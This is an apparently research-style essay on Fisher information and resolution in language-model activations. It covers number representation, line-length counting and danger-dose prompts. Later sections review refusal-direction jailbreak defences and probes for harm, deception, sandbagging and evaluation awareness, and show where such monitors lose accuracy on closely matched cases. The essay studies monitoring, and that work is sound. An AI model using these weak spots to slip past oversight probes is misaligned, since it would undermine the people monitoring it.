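Cacioli attributes the stretching mainly to the way numbers are written. The boost made predictions worse for temperature, where "hot" and "cold" are familiar categories but the written form of the number doesn't change at 22 °C. Cacioli also gave the models made-up words such as "glorp" and "blicket" with a stated order, and an arbitrary boundary in that order produced gains of only 0.004 to 0.017. When asked whether numbers had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen switched their answer at or near 10, although all six models had the extra distance.

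The temperature result is only weak evidence against learned categories in general. The boundary between hot and cold is vague and depends on context, as Cacioli acknowledges. The temperatures also ranged from −20 to 100, and changes in how the numbers are written, such as losing the minus sign, could have obscured a small effect at 22 °C.

Llama 3 is the most informative case because it receives "9" and "10" as one token each. Most of the models receive "10" as two digit tokens, so their input itself changes abruptly after "9". Llama 3's gain at 100 was still larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of characters is enough. But Llama 3 receives an arbitrary code for each token instead of its characters, so it must have learned from its training text that "10" belongs with "11" more than with "9". It learned this before instruction tuning,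 since the base version had nearly the same pattern as the instruction-tuned one. Written form may still explain why the training text treats two-digit numbers as a group.

Cacioli's distances show warping, but they don't give a discrimination threshold. The study averaged over sentences, which removes the variation that would serve as noise, and it did not estimate a noise covariance. A longer step from 9 to 10 doesn't make the two numbers easier to tell apart if the activations also vary proportionally more in that direction from sentence to sentence. Four sentences per number would also be far too few to estimate the covariance of thousands of coordinates.

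The models' answers could not be used to estimate a threshold either, because four of the models were right at least 99.9% of the time when asked which of two numbers was larger, and the other two were at chance. Five of the six did favour one answer more strongly when the two numbers were on opposite sides of a boundary. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3, Cacioli also added to the activations a vector that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's preference by 0.62 logits at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the warping was much stronger.

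### A prediction about refusal training

Applied to refusals, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory suggests that training a model to refuse unsafe requests may compress the differences among clearly unsafe ones. Where nearly all requests count as unsafe, F_cat is close to zero, so telling them apart barely helps the model predict the label. This is a conjecture, since the experiments above used points, images and numbers.

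There are also good reasons to doubt it. Refusal training comes after a model has learned to predict large amounts of text, and predicting text requires finer distinctions than safe or unsafe. For example, an account of a fatal poisoning continues differently from an account of a mild one. A model may also have to choose between a warning, partial help and emergency advice, so it may need to track severity even among requests that it should not fully answer.

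Researchers could test the prediction by measuring d′ for the same pairs of prompts before and after refusal training, varying the wording at each danger level to estimate the noise. The danger scale has no natural unit, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions of the model, because an unusually large step on the scale is equally large for both. The prompts on either side of the boundary should use similar vocabulary, because otherwise a sharp change in activations could come from particular words, just as the jump at 10 may come from an extra digit.

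The comparison would also distinguish two outcomes that look alike after training. Suppose d′ starts at 1 both for a step across the refusal boundary and for a step between two clearly unsafe levels. If training raises the first to 2 and leaves the second at 1, the model has sharpened the boundary without losing detail about severity. If the second instead falls to 0.5, the model has lost detail, and a linear monitor would need a difference in danger about twice as large as before to detect it equally well.

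## Do models separate common values more finely than rare ones?

A network with limited capacity might distinguish values most finely near category boundaries, but it might also do so where values are common. If mild cases occur a hundred times as often as severe ones, a fine distinction between mild cases has a hundred times as many chances to be useful. Neuroscientists call this focus on common values efficient coding. If it applied to how language models represent danger, they could distinguish the most severe cases least finely because those cases are rare.

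### From frequency to Weber's law

Ganguli and Simoncelli worked out what efficient coding predicts for neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. They assumed a fixed number of neurons, N, and a fixed average number of spikes per second, R, but allowed the neurons to cluster around some values of the variable s. The density d(s) is the number of neurons per unit of s, and g(s) is the height of their tuning curves. Where neurons are denser, their curves are also narrower, so about the same number respond to every value.

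For independent Poisson neurons, Fisher information is the sum of f′²/f. Doubling the density d doubles every slope f′, which quadruples the Fisher information. Doubling the height g also doubles every slope, but it doubles f as well, so the Fisher information only doubles. The Fisher information is therefore proportional to d²g.

When noise is low, the mutual information between s and the responses rises with the average logarithm of the Fisher information,

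∫ p(s) log[d(s)² g(s)] ds,

where p(s) is how common each value is. At the maximum, an extra neuron must be worth the same wherever we put it. Extra density at s is worth 2p/d, so d has to be proportional to p. Taller curves at s are worth p/g, but their cost in spikes is also proportional to p, because those neurons fire mainly when s occurs. The two factors of p cancel, so g is the same everywhere. This gives

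√I(s) ∝ p(s),

and a threshold proportional to 1/p(s).

Suppose frequency falls as 1/s, so that a value of 100 is ten times rarer than a value of 10. The threshold, or smallest noticeable change, is then a fixed fraction of the starting value s. This is Weber's law. For example, someone who can just tell 10 grams from 12 can just tell 100 grams from 120, and has a Weber fraction of 20%. Adding up √I along the scale gives a logarithm, so pairs of values with the same ratio are equally easy to tell apart.

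The result depends on the limits on neurons and spikes, since without them the population could have high resolution everywhere. It also depends on the goal: if the code minimises the average squared threshold, the threshold is proportional to p^(−1/4). When frequency falls as 1/s, the threshold grows only about threefold from s = 10 to s = 1,000, instead of a hundredfold. Squaring makes very high thresholds add much more to the average, so the best code keeps some resolution for rare values.

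Data on human perception favour the first goal. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, tested the theory on two properties of sounds and three of images, including pitch and tilt. They estimated how common each value is from sound recordings and photographs, and took thresholds from published experiments. The first goal's predicted curves matched the thresholds well, and far better than the second goal's. Because N and R are unknown, they left each curve's overall scale free, so the comparison tests only how thresholds vary from one value to another. For visual speed, they inferred how common each value is from the thresholds themselves, so that case is not an independent check.

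### Common tilts in an image network

Training can impose limits on artificial networks, even though they don't have a limited supply of spikes. Jeon and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images of tilted stripes, using an encoder that compresses each image into five numbers. Horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common in training. They computed Fisher information from the encoder's Jacobian, which amounts to assuming equal noise on all five numbers, and its square root, √I, peaked at those two orientations.

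The training procedure encouraged this pattern by pushing the five numbers towards an even spread over a fixed range. If a single number z encodes tilt and is spread perfectly evenly, a band of tilts with twice as many images takes up twice as much of the range of z. The slope of z is therefore proportional to p, and so is √I.

An earlier network, which Ari Benjamin and colleagues trained to reconstruct its input, had no such restriction. Jeon and colleagues report that its Fisher information followed the frequency of the stimuli during training, but evened out once training had converged. A network with spare capacity may thus learn common values first and catch up on rare ones later. A language model has thousands of coordinates per layer, but it also has to represent many variables, so it isn't clear which case it resembles.

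### Numbers, durations and distances

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for efficient coding in language models, using a collection of web pages as a stand-in for the models' training data. Across about 6 million mentions of whole numbers up to 1,000, the frequency of a number s fell as 1/s^0.77, a little more slowly than 1/s.

Cacioli tested two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged the activations over the sentences and measured the distance between every pair of averages at 16 later layers. In all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer, differences between logarithms predicted these distances better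 than plain differences did, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.96. Digit boundaries also had an effect, but the logarithm explained several times as much of the variance.

For numbers, the layout is closer to a logarithm than efficient coding predicts. If √I is proportional to s^(−0.77), integrating it along the scale gives s^0.23. When Cacioli fitted a power of s to the distances, the best exponent was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. Curvature may explain some of the difference. If the activations lie along a curve, the straight-line distance between two far-apart numbers is much shorter than the path between them, which can make the scale look more compressed than it is.

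A logarithmic layout could also arise without efficient coding. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* proves that this kind of regularity produces simple shapes in word-embedding models, such as a circle of months. This explanation does not require some words to be more common than others. A similar argument might give a logarithmic layout for numbers if how often two numbers occur together depended mainly on their ratio. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to train models on text with altered number frequencies, which Cacioli did not do.

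We also can't infer from the overall layout how well a model separates neighbouring numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes features in language models that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Such features could separate 46 from 47 even though the logarithms of the two numbers are almost equal. Cacioli's study could hardly have detected these features among larger numbers, because every number it used from 20 upwards is a multiple of 10.

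### Ordered activations, unreliable answers

Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities was larger, using expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The table includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was added later and whose activations had the same logarithmic layout for numbers.

| Test | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in different formats, correct | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
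| Weber fraction for those numbers | 20% | 53% | 18% |
| Numbers written in digits, correct | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Durations, correct | 47.9% | 47.1% | not tested |
| Distances, correct | 49.7% | 50.0% | not tested |

Llama's Weber fraction is within the human range of about 10% to 25%, and its accuracy depended on the ratio between the numbers. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between them. Even with ordinary digits, Mistral did no better than chance because its answers depended on the position of the options, so it seems to have trouble answering the question rather than representing the numbers.

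The Weber fractions are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 4% to 36% for Llama and 4% to 153% for Qwen. Llama was right 75% of the time when the larger number exceeded the smaller by only 5%, but only 89% of the time when it was three times as large. If a 20% threshold were Llama's only limitation, it would almost never be wrong when one number was three times the other, so many of its errors must have another cause, such as misreading an expression.

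Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and distances, although their activations put both in logarithmic order. Mixed units are the likely cause. The activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were far apart, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

Changing the activations affected the answers mainly in early layers. Cacioli shifted them along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of a number. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the answer probabilities about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Mistral's answers also barely changed after a shift at a late layer. The later layers may still use number size in a form that a shift along a straight line doesn't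 affect.

### Distance is not the inverse of precision

Cacioli also tested whether "precision" falls as numbers get larger, defining precision as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring activations. Precision therefore falls as that distance grows, whereas Fisher information rises, in proportion to the square of the distance if the step and the noise stay the same.

The size of the step between values also matters. In a logarithmic layout, 9 and 10 are as far apart as 90 and 100, so Cacioli's precision is the same for both pairs. But the second step is ten times as large, so with equal noise the Fisher information per squared unit is 100 times lower. In Llama, Cacioli's precision fell as numbers got larger, but it didn't do so consistently in the other models, and the planned test failed overall. Because this precision can stay constant while Fisher information per squared unit falls,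 the failed test isn't evidence against finer resolution for small numbers.

That test did not measure noise, but a follow-up measured something close to it, the spread of activations across the five sentences. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) found that this spread decreased as numbers got larger. Along the main axis of number size, the standard deviation was roughly proportional to s^(−0.19) in Llama and s^(−0.21) in Mistral. Cacioli contrasts this with biological systems, in which the spread grows in proportion to size.

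But if the spacing is already logarithmic, Weber's law holds only if the noise is constant. The slope falls as 1/s, so noise that grew in proportion to s would make the threshold proportional to s². The noise measured in Llama scales as s^(−0.19), which would make the threshold proportional to s × s^(−0.19) = s^0.81. As s goes from 10 to 1,000, the threshold would rise about 42-fold, compared with 100-fold under Weber's law.

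This estimate is rough because it uses five sentences per number, a single axis and a slope inferred from the overall layout. Cacioli also found that more common numbers had a larger spread (rank correlation about 0.84), which would partly offset the advantage of being further apart. Common numbers also tend to be small, so these data can't cleanly separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

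Under Weber's law, multiplying both numbers by ten should leave a comparison equally hard. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested models that convert a text into one list of numbers for search. Given a question about who owns over 15% of a company, for example, a model should place "a 20% stake" closer to the question than "a 5% stake". One of the better models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, chose correctly 62.5% of the time with single-digit numbers. Multiplying the numbers by 10, 100 and 1,000 lowered its accuracy to 61.0%, 55.8% and 54.7%, so larger numbers were harder even at the same ratio. But dividing them by 10 raised accuracy to 69.2%, although 0.8 is probably less common in text than 8. The way a number is written therefore seems to matter as well as its frequency.

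### Counting the characters in a line

Models also track quantities that never appear in the text. In documents with a fixed line width, a new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. To predict the break, a model has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, although its input is tokens of different lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

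The researchers averaged the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie in order along a twisting curve, and just six directions capture 95% of the variance between them. Ten learned features cover this curve, much as neurons with different preferred tilts cover the range of tilts. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Replacing the activation for one count with the average for another changed the model's prediction of where the line should break.

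The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart using only six directions and without very large activations. On a straight line, spacing 150 counts far enough apart to stand out from the noise would require some very large activations, which cause problems in a transformer. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts well but use up 150 directions. The curve does bring some distant counts closer together than they would otherwise be, which Fisher information at a single count would not detect.

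Gurnee and colleagues did not calculate Fisher information, but their probes' typical error of 5 characters gives some idea of the resolution. If the errors were unbiased and equally large at every count, the threshold at d′ = 1 would be at most 5 characters.

Efficient coding predicts the widening ranges, because Ganguli and Simoncelli's solution has wider tuning curves for rarer values. High counts are rarer because every line of more than ten characters passes through a count of 10, but only long lines reach 140. The ranges could also widen because the model builds its count from the lengths of individual tokens, so small errors can add up over a long line. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing models trained on text with different line lengths.

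Open models learn similar curves, though some learn them less well. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes to predict the character count. The best probes explained 87% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 85% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 36% in GPT-2. The stronger models had smooth, ordered curves. T-Tech examined individual features in two of these models and found features that peaked at particular counts in both.

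Model size does not explain the differences. GPT-2-XL predicted 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. T-Tech suggests that Pythia's training data contained more text formatted this way. That would fit the idea that models distinguish values more finely where this helps them predict their training text, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### Variables without a clean line

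Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for one-dimensional structure in how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code, the row and column in a table, and the size of numbers. For brackets and table columns, one direction captured more than 90% of the variance between average activations. Indentation usually needed two or three directions. Number size needed four or five, and its average activations had no clear order.

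Bassi and Tomar's study and Cacioli's measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Bassi and Tomar took numbers from ordinary web text and grouped them by power of ten, whereas Cacioli put individual numbers into the same five sentences. Differences in context may have hidden an order that is visible when the wording is fixed. This matters for safety monitoring because real prompts vary at least as much as web text.

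The bracket results show that a clean line doesn't guarantee fine resolution. In Gemma-2-2B, text outside any brackets had a distinct average activation, but the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, so most of the line separates "outside" from "inside". Probes that chose among 11 depths were at least 99% accurate on their training examples and 53% to 57% accurate on new ones, so they overfit substantially but still did well above chance (9%). The averages don't give a threshold without the noise covariance.

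Words that describe a degree may be a better comparison for danger than bracket depth. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The adjectives, from "tiny" to "gigantic", were the most tightly ordered. Each set had its own group of directions, with no sign of a general direction for order, so we can't assume that a model arranges levels of danger the way it arranges numbers.

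### Would rare, severe cases blur together?

If √I were proportional to frequency for danger too, a level that is ten times rarer in the training text would have a threshold ten times as high. A model could then distinguish a mild rash from a bad one but represent accidents with 10 and 1,000 deaths almost identically. If training instead favoured a low average squared threshold, the rarer level's threshold would be only about 1.8 times as high. None of these experiments measured how finely a model separates rare but severe cases.

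The effect may be weaker than this, or even reversed, for two reasons. First, the relevant frequency is how often a case appears in the training text, which can differ from how often it happens. Newspapers, for instance, report fatal accidents much more readily than minor ones. Second, *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026), a review, notes that efficient codes should favour behaviourally relevant values as well as common ones. For a language model, a rare distinction may be worth keeping if it strongly affects the text that follows. For example, a report of 1,000 deaths will probably continue very differently from a report of 10.

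Researchers could test the prediction by comparing hazards whose severe cases are common in the training text with hazards whose severe cases are rare. Published accounts of plane crashes may mostly concern deaths, while accounts of kitchen burns may mostly concern minor injuries. If frequency determines resolution, a model should separate severe cases more finely for plane crashes and mild cases more finely for burns. If the model separates severe cases poorly for both hazards, rarity in the training text is unlikely to be the main reason.

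## What has been measured along scales that matter for safety?

The experiment closest to a tuning curve for danger is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and raised X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They were studying emotions, so they recorded how far the model's activations pointed in directions associated with emotions such as "afraid" and "calm".

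To find these directions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt a given emotion. For each of 171 emotions, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Then they removed any part of the result that lay along the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text. This step works like a crude version of multiplying by Σ⁻¹, because it discounts directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

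They measured the cosine of the angle between the activation and each emotion's direction, at the last token before the reply and about two thirds of the way through the network. For six scenarios, they plotted each emotion's cosine against the number in the message. The "afraid" cosine rises with the dose in one scenario and with the number of hours without food in another.

In a related experiment, the user claims to feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the doses along a "terrified" direction. Later layers responded more strongly to 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest just before the reply. Since the user sounds equally happy in both messages, the gap is good evidence that the response depends on what the dose means and not just on the digits.

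It is less clear whether the curves measure danger, because the "afraid" curve may partly show how alarmed the reply will sound. Responses along the emotion directions predict the reply's emotional tone with a correlation of 0.87 when measured just before the reply, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message. The alarm in the reply could level off once a dose is high enough to call for an urgent warning, even if the model still distinguishes higher doses in some other way.

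### The same prompts in Llama 3.1

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories. To check the directions, Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that each implied an emotion without naming it. The intended emotion scored highest in 9 of them.

For the numerical prompts, Hong tested four directions ("afraid", "calm", "happy" and "sad") in six scenarios, which gives 24 trends. Hong measured each trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the response rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. Of the 24 trends, 19 had the expected sign, and 20 had a correlation with an absolute value above 0.7. Five trends had the wrong sign and only four were weak, so at least one strong trend had the wrong sign.

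The signs are better evidence than the sizes. Cacioli found that language models arrange numbers roughly by magnitude, so the response along a direction could change steadily with the dose just because the number gets larger. Nineteen of the 24 signs were correct, whereas guessing would give about 12. But the 24 tests are not independent, because directions for opposite emotions, such as "afraid" and "calm", tend to point in opposite ways. The number of independent tests is probably closer to six than to 24.

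The vertical axis of Hong's plots is labelled as cosine similarity but runs from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine can't go beyond −1 or 1. Hong attributes the larger values to Llama's larger activations, but the length of an activation doesn't affect a cosine. The plots must therefore show something else, perhaps unscaled projections. This probably makes little difference to the trends, but we can't compare the heights of the curves with those for Claude, which stay between about −0.08 and 0.08.

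### A perfect trend with a flat stretch

Both studies report tuning curves along chosen directions, but neither reports a noise covariance, a discrimination threshold or the resolution at each dose. Each scenario has only one wording. This is a good way to show that the number matters, but it leaves no variation to treat as noise.

A rank correlation doesn't supply this missing information, because it ignores the size of each step. Suppose a score rises with the dose as in the table below, and rewording the message makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1 at every dose. The last column shows how often someone could tell from one score which of the two doses produced it.

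| Step in dose | Change in average score | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 grams | 0 to 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 2 to 3 grams | 1 to 3 | 2 | 84% |
| 3 to 4 grams | 3 to 7 | 4 | 98% |
| 4 to 5 grams | 7 to 9 | 2 | 84% |
| 5 to 6 grams | 9 to 9.1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 6 to 7 grams | 9.1 to 9.2 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 7 to 8 grams | 9.2 to 9.3 | 0.1 | 52% |

The average score rises at every step, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.93. But the score barely distinguishes doses above 5 grams, where the threshold at d′ = 1 is 10 grams, more than the whole range. Someone using the score to compare 5 grams with 8 would be right only 56% of the time.

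The model may still distinguish doses where the plotted curve is flat. If rewording changed the score by only 0.05 at high doses, each of the last three steps would have a d′ of 2. The doses could also be easy to tell apart along another direction, since the "afraid" direction was chosen to separate emotions in stories, not doses in messages. Researchers would need many reworded messages at each dose to measure linear Fisher information, which uses the direction that best separates the doses.

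### Harmfulness as a projection

Another common score comes from the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Researchers subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, then scale the result to length 1. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a continuous score, although the original prompts were labeled only as harmful or harmless.

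Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, use this score to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. Their system extracts the parts of the conversation that seem to reveal the user's intent, scores them, and halts the reply if their average score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for benign prompts. With this defence, close to 3% of jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

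The cut-off, two standard deviations above the benign mean, takes noise into account because it depends on how much the score varies among benign prompts. But it measures distance from harmless text, and the researchers didn't test whether the score also separates moderately harmful requests from very harmful ones.

There is also more than one direction that separates harmful from benign prompts well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared the usual refusal direction, which comes from the last token, with a harm direction that takes each coordinate's maximum over the prompt's tokens. In four instruction-tuned models, the two directions were about 73° apart, yet both separated the prompts well. Scores along the two directions could rank a set of severe requests differently, and the binary labels couldn't be used to decide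 which ranking is better.

Llorente-Saguer mainly measured AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive case, such as a harmful prompt, scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Llorente-Saguer also measured the share of harmful prompts caught when the cut-off wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Across 12 small models, the best method had an average AUC of 0.982 but caught only 80% of harmful prompts at that cut-off.

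### Scales with the middle removed

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests probes for flagging conversations that could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o rated how much was at stake in each text from 1 to 10, but the researchers then reduced the ratings to "high" and "low". To avoid ambiguous labels, they removed texts rated 4 to 7 from both the training and the test data.

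This is reasonable for training a detector, but it removes the cases that would show where the probe's scores start to overlap. The remaining cases can be very far apart. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), for example, issuing a tornado warning is high-stakes and looking up last year's energy consumption is low-stakes.

Deception studies do something similar. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) started with responses labelled honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and dropped the ambiguous ones. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on true and false answers.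 The false answers came from models playing characters such as a flat-earther.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction for awareness of being tested from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also used two labels, testing and deployment.

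| Variable | Source | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | McKenzie and colleagues | High or low | Mean AUC above 0.95 on development data; 43% caught at 1% false alarms |
| Deception | Yoo and Skapars | Honest or deceptive | AUC of 0.87 and 0.71 (insider trading) and 0.61 (sandbagging) |
| Lying in character | von Klinski and colleagues | True or false | AUC of 0.86 to 0.94 for most earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B |
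| Being tested | Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation or deployment | AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models |
| Being tested | *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* | Testing or deployment | AUC of 0.81 at the best layer |

Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with a graded score. A judge model rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly each output showed that the model thought it was being tested. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for random directions. We can learn little about resolution from this result, because the judge gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The prompts also all came from one benchmark, so they hardly varied in how much they resembled a test.

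In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a judge model grades outputs from 1 (the truth) to 10 (the most convincing lie). The grades measure how persuasive a lie is, not how far it departs from the truth. The harm probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) predict binary labels. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores.

### Why a high AUC says little about neighbouring cases

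An AUC depends on which cases researchers compare. If the scores in both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one. So a large d′ gives a high AUC, even if the scores don't distinguish intermediate cases or cases within the same group.

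For example, suppose model A's average score rises by 0.5 with each level of a ten-point danger scale, while model B's average score is 0 up to level 5 and 3.5 from level 6 upwards. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the test compares level 2 with level 9, both models have a d′ of 3.5 and an AUC of 0.993. If it compares level 8 with level 9, the AUC is 0.64 for model A and 0.5 (chance) for model B.

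Probes can lose much of their accuracy when harmful and harmless requests are more alike. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in five models. Their AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 on similarly clear cases, but 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar phrasing. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, d′ fell from about 4 to between 0.7 and 1.5. The cut-off chosen on the clear cases would have blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs.

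Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs in three of the models, and they recovered the distinction, so the loss doesn't show that the activations blur these cases. Yoo and Skapars found the same for deception. Probes trained on the target datasets had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, compared with 0.61 to 0.87 for the transferred probe. As with the "afraid" direction, a poor score along one direction is only a lower limit on what another readout could achieve.

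We also can't predict the loss from the AUC on easy cases. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* trained a probe on English prompts and applied it to translations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its AUC on easy comparisons was 1.000 for French and 0.998 for Telugu. On prompts with similar surface wording, its AUC was 0.993 for French and 0.791 for Telugu.

A high AUC can come from the wrong variable. In von Klinski and colleagues' original data, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than chance.

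### Studies with some of the ingredients

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers from 2025 and 2026, found no study that computes linear Fisher information along a safety-relevant variable in a language model. Such a study could have been published elsewhere or before 2025.

Several studies come close to measuring Fisher information along a scale that matters for safety, each in one respect. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) uses the matrix form of linear Fisher information to derive d′ for a small change in a network's input from the network's Jacobian and a noise covariance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a covariance with honesty probes, but it does so to compare the directions of different probes, which helps predict how well a probe will work on new data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calculates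 d′ from activations projected onto a line, but it does so for two classes, and the distance between them on a scale is unknown.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) may have the most suitable prompts. Its 300 requests cover ten topics at five levels of harm, and each has two paraphrases, so the set varies somewhat in wording as well as in harm. The study used these prompts to test whether models can predict their own refusals, and its d′ measures the accuracy of those predictions. It reports no activations, although one of the four models, Llama 405B, has public weights.

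Recording activations for these prompts would not be enough to measure resolution reliably. Most levels have about 150 prompts, including paraphrases, and the bias-corrected estimator needs far more for a layer with thousands of coordinates. The level 5 requests also come from an existing dataset, AdvBench, so the difference between levels 4 and 5 may partly reflect a change of style or punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that AdvBench's harmful prompts always end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another common dataset usually don't, so a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by the last character.

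## Does the model act on every distinction that its activations carry?

If a probe can separate two danger levels, the activations carry the difference, but the model's later layers may not use it. A linear probe may also miss a difference that only a nonlinear calculation can extract. Full Fisher information, J, measures how much information about the danger level the activations carry. Linear Fisher information measures how much of it a linear readout can extract, and output Fisher information measures how much differences in danger level affect the model's next-token prediction.

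### Later layers cannot add information

Suppose a network computes a response y from an earlier response x, and the variable θ affects y only through x. The data-processing inequality then states that

J_y(θ) ≤ J_x(θ).

Li and Huang (2023), in *A statistical resolution measure of fluorescence microscopy with finite photons*, derive this for image processing from a chain rule. The information in x and y together is the information in x plus whatever y adds once x is known. In this case y adds nothing, because θ affects it only through x. Splitting the same total the other way gives

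J_x = J_y + J_{x|y},

where J_{x|y} is what x adds once y is known. This term can't be negative, so J_y can't exceed J_x. Ferrie (2014), in *The best Fisher is upstream*, notes that the inequality also holds if the processing adds random noise, provided that the noise doesn't depend on θ once x is known. The two sides are equal only if y keeps everything in x that bears on θ.

Linear Fisher information can still rise from one layer to the next. Suppose a coordinate x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance θ. Its mean doesn't depend on θ, so its linear Fisher information is zero, although its full Fisher information J is 1/(2θ²). If the next layer computes x², the result has mean θ and variance 2θ², so its linear Fisher information is 1/(2θ²), equal to J.

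In a transformer, x has to include the activations at every position in the text. The last token's activation in a later layer also depends on earlier tokens, so J at the last token alone can rise with depth without violating the inequality.

The inequality also requires one consistent noise model. If a layer stretches a coordinate tenfold, it also stretches the noise from rewording, so J stays the same. But someone who assumes fresh noise of variance 1 at every layer would find 100 times as much information along that coordinate, as if the layer had created it.

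Output Fisher information treats the activation as exactly known, so it can exceed the information that the activations carry when the wording varies. A fair comparison uses next-token probabilities averaged over the rewordings at each danger level. Suppose that at a given danger level, "yes" has a probability of 0.9 for half the rewordings and 0.1 for the rest, and its logit relative to "no" always rises by 2 per unit of danger. The output Fisher information is 0.36 for each prompt. But the average probability is 0.5 and rises by 0.18 per unit, so its Fisher information is only 0.18²/0.25 = 0.13. The inequality applies to this lower figure.

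Information can also be easily lost to noise added after a layer. Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2017), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, simulated two populations of 100 neurons with the same tuning curves and the same linear Fisher information, but different noise correlations. When they added equal noise to the signals each population sent to a second layer, one population passed on much more information than the other.

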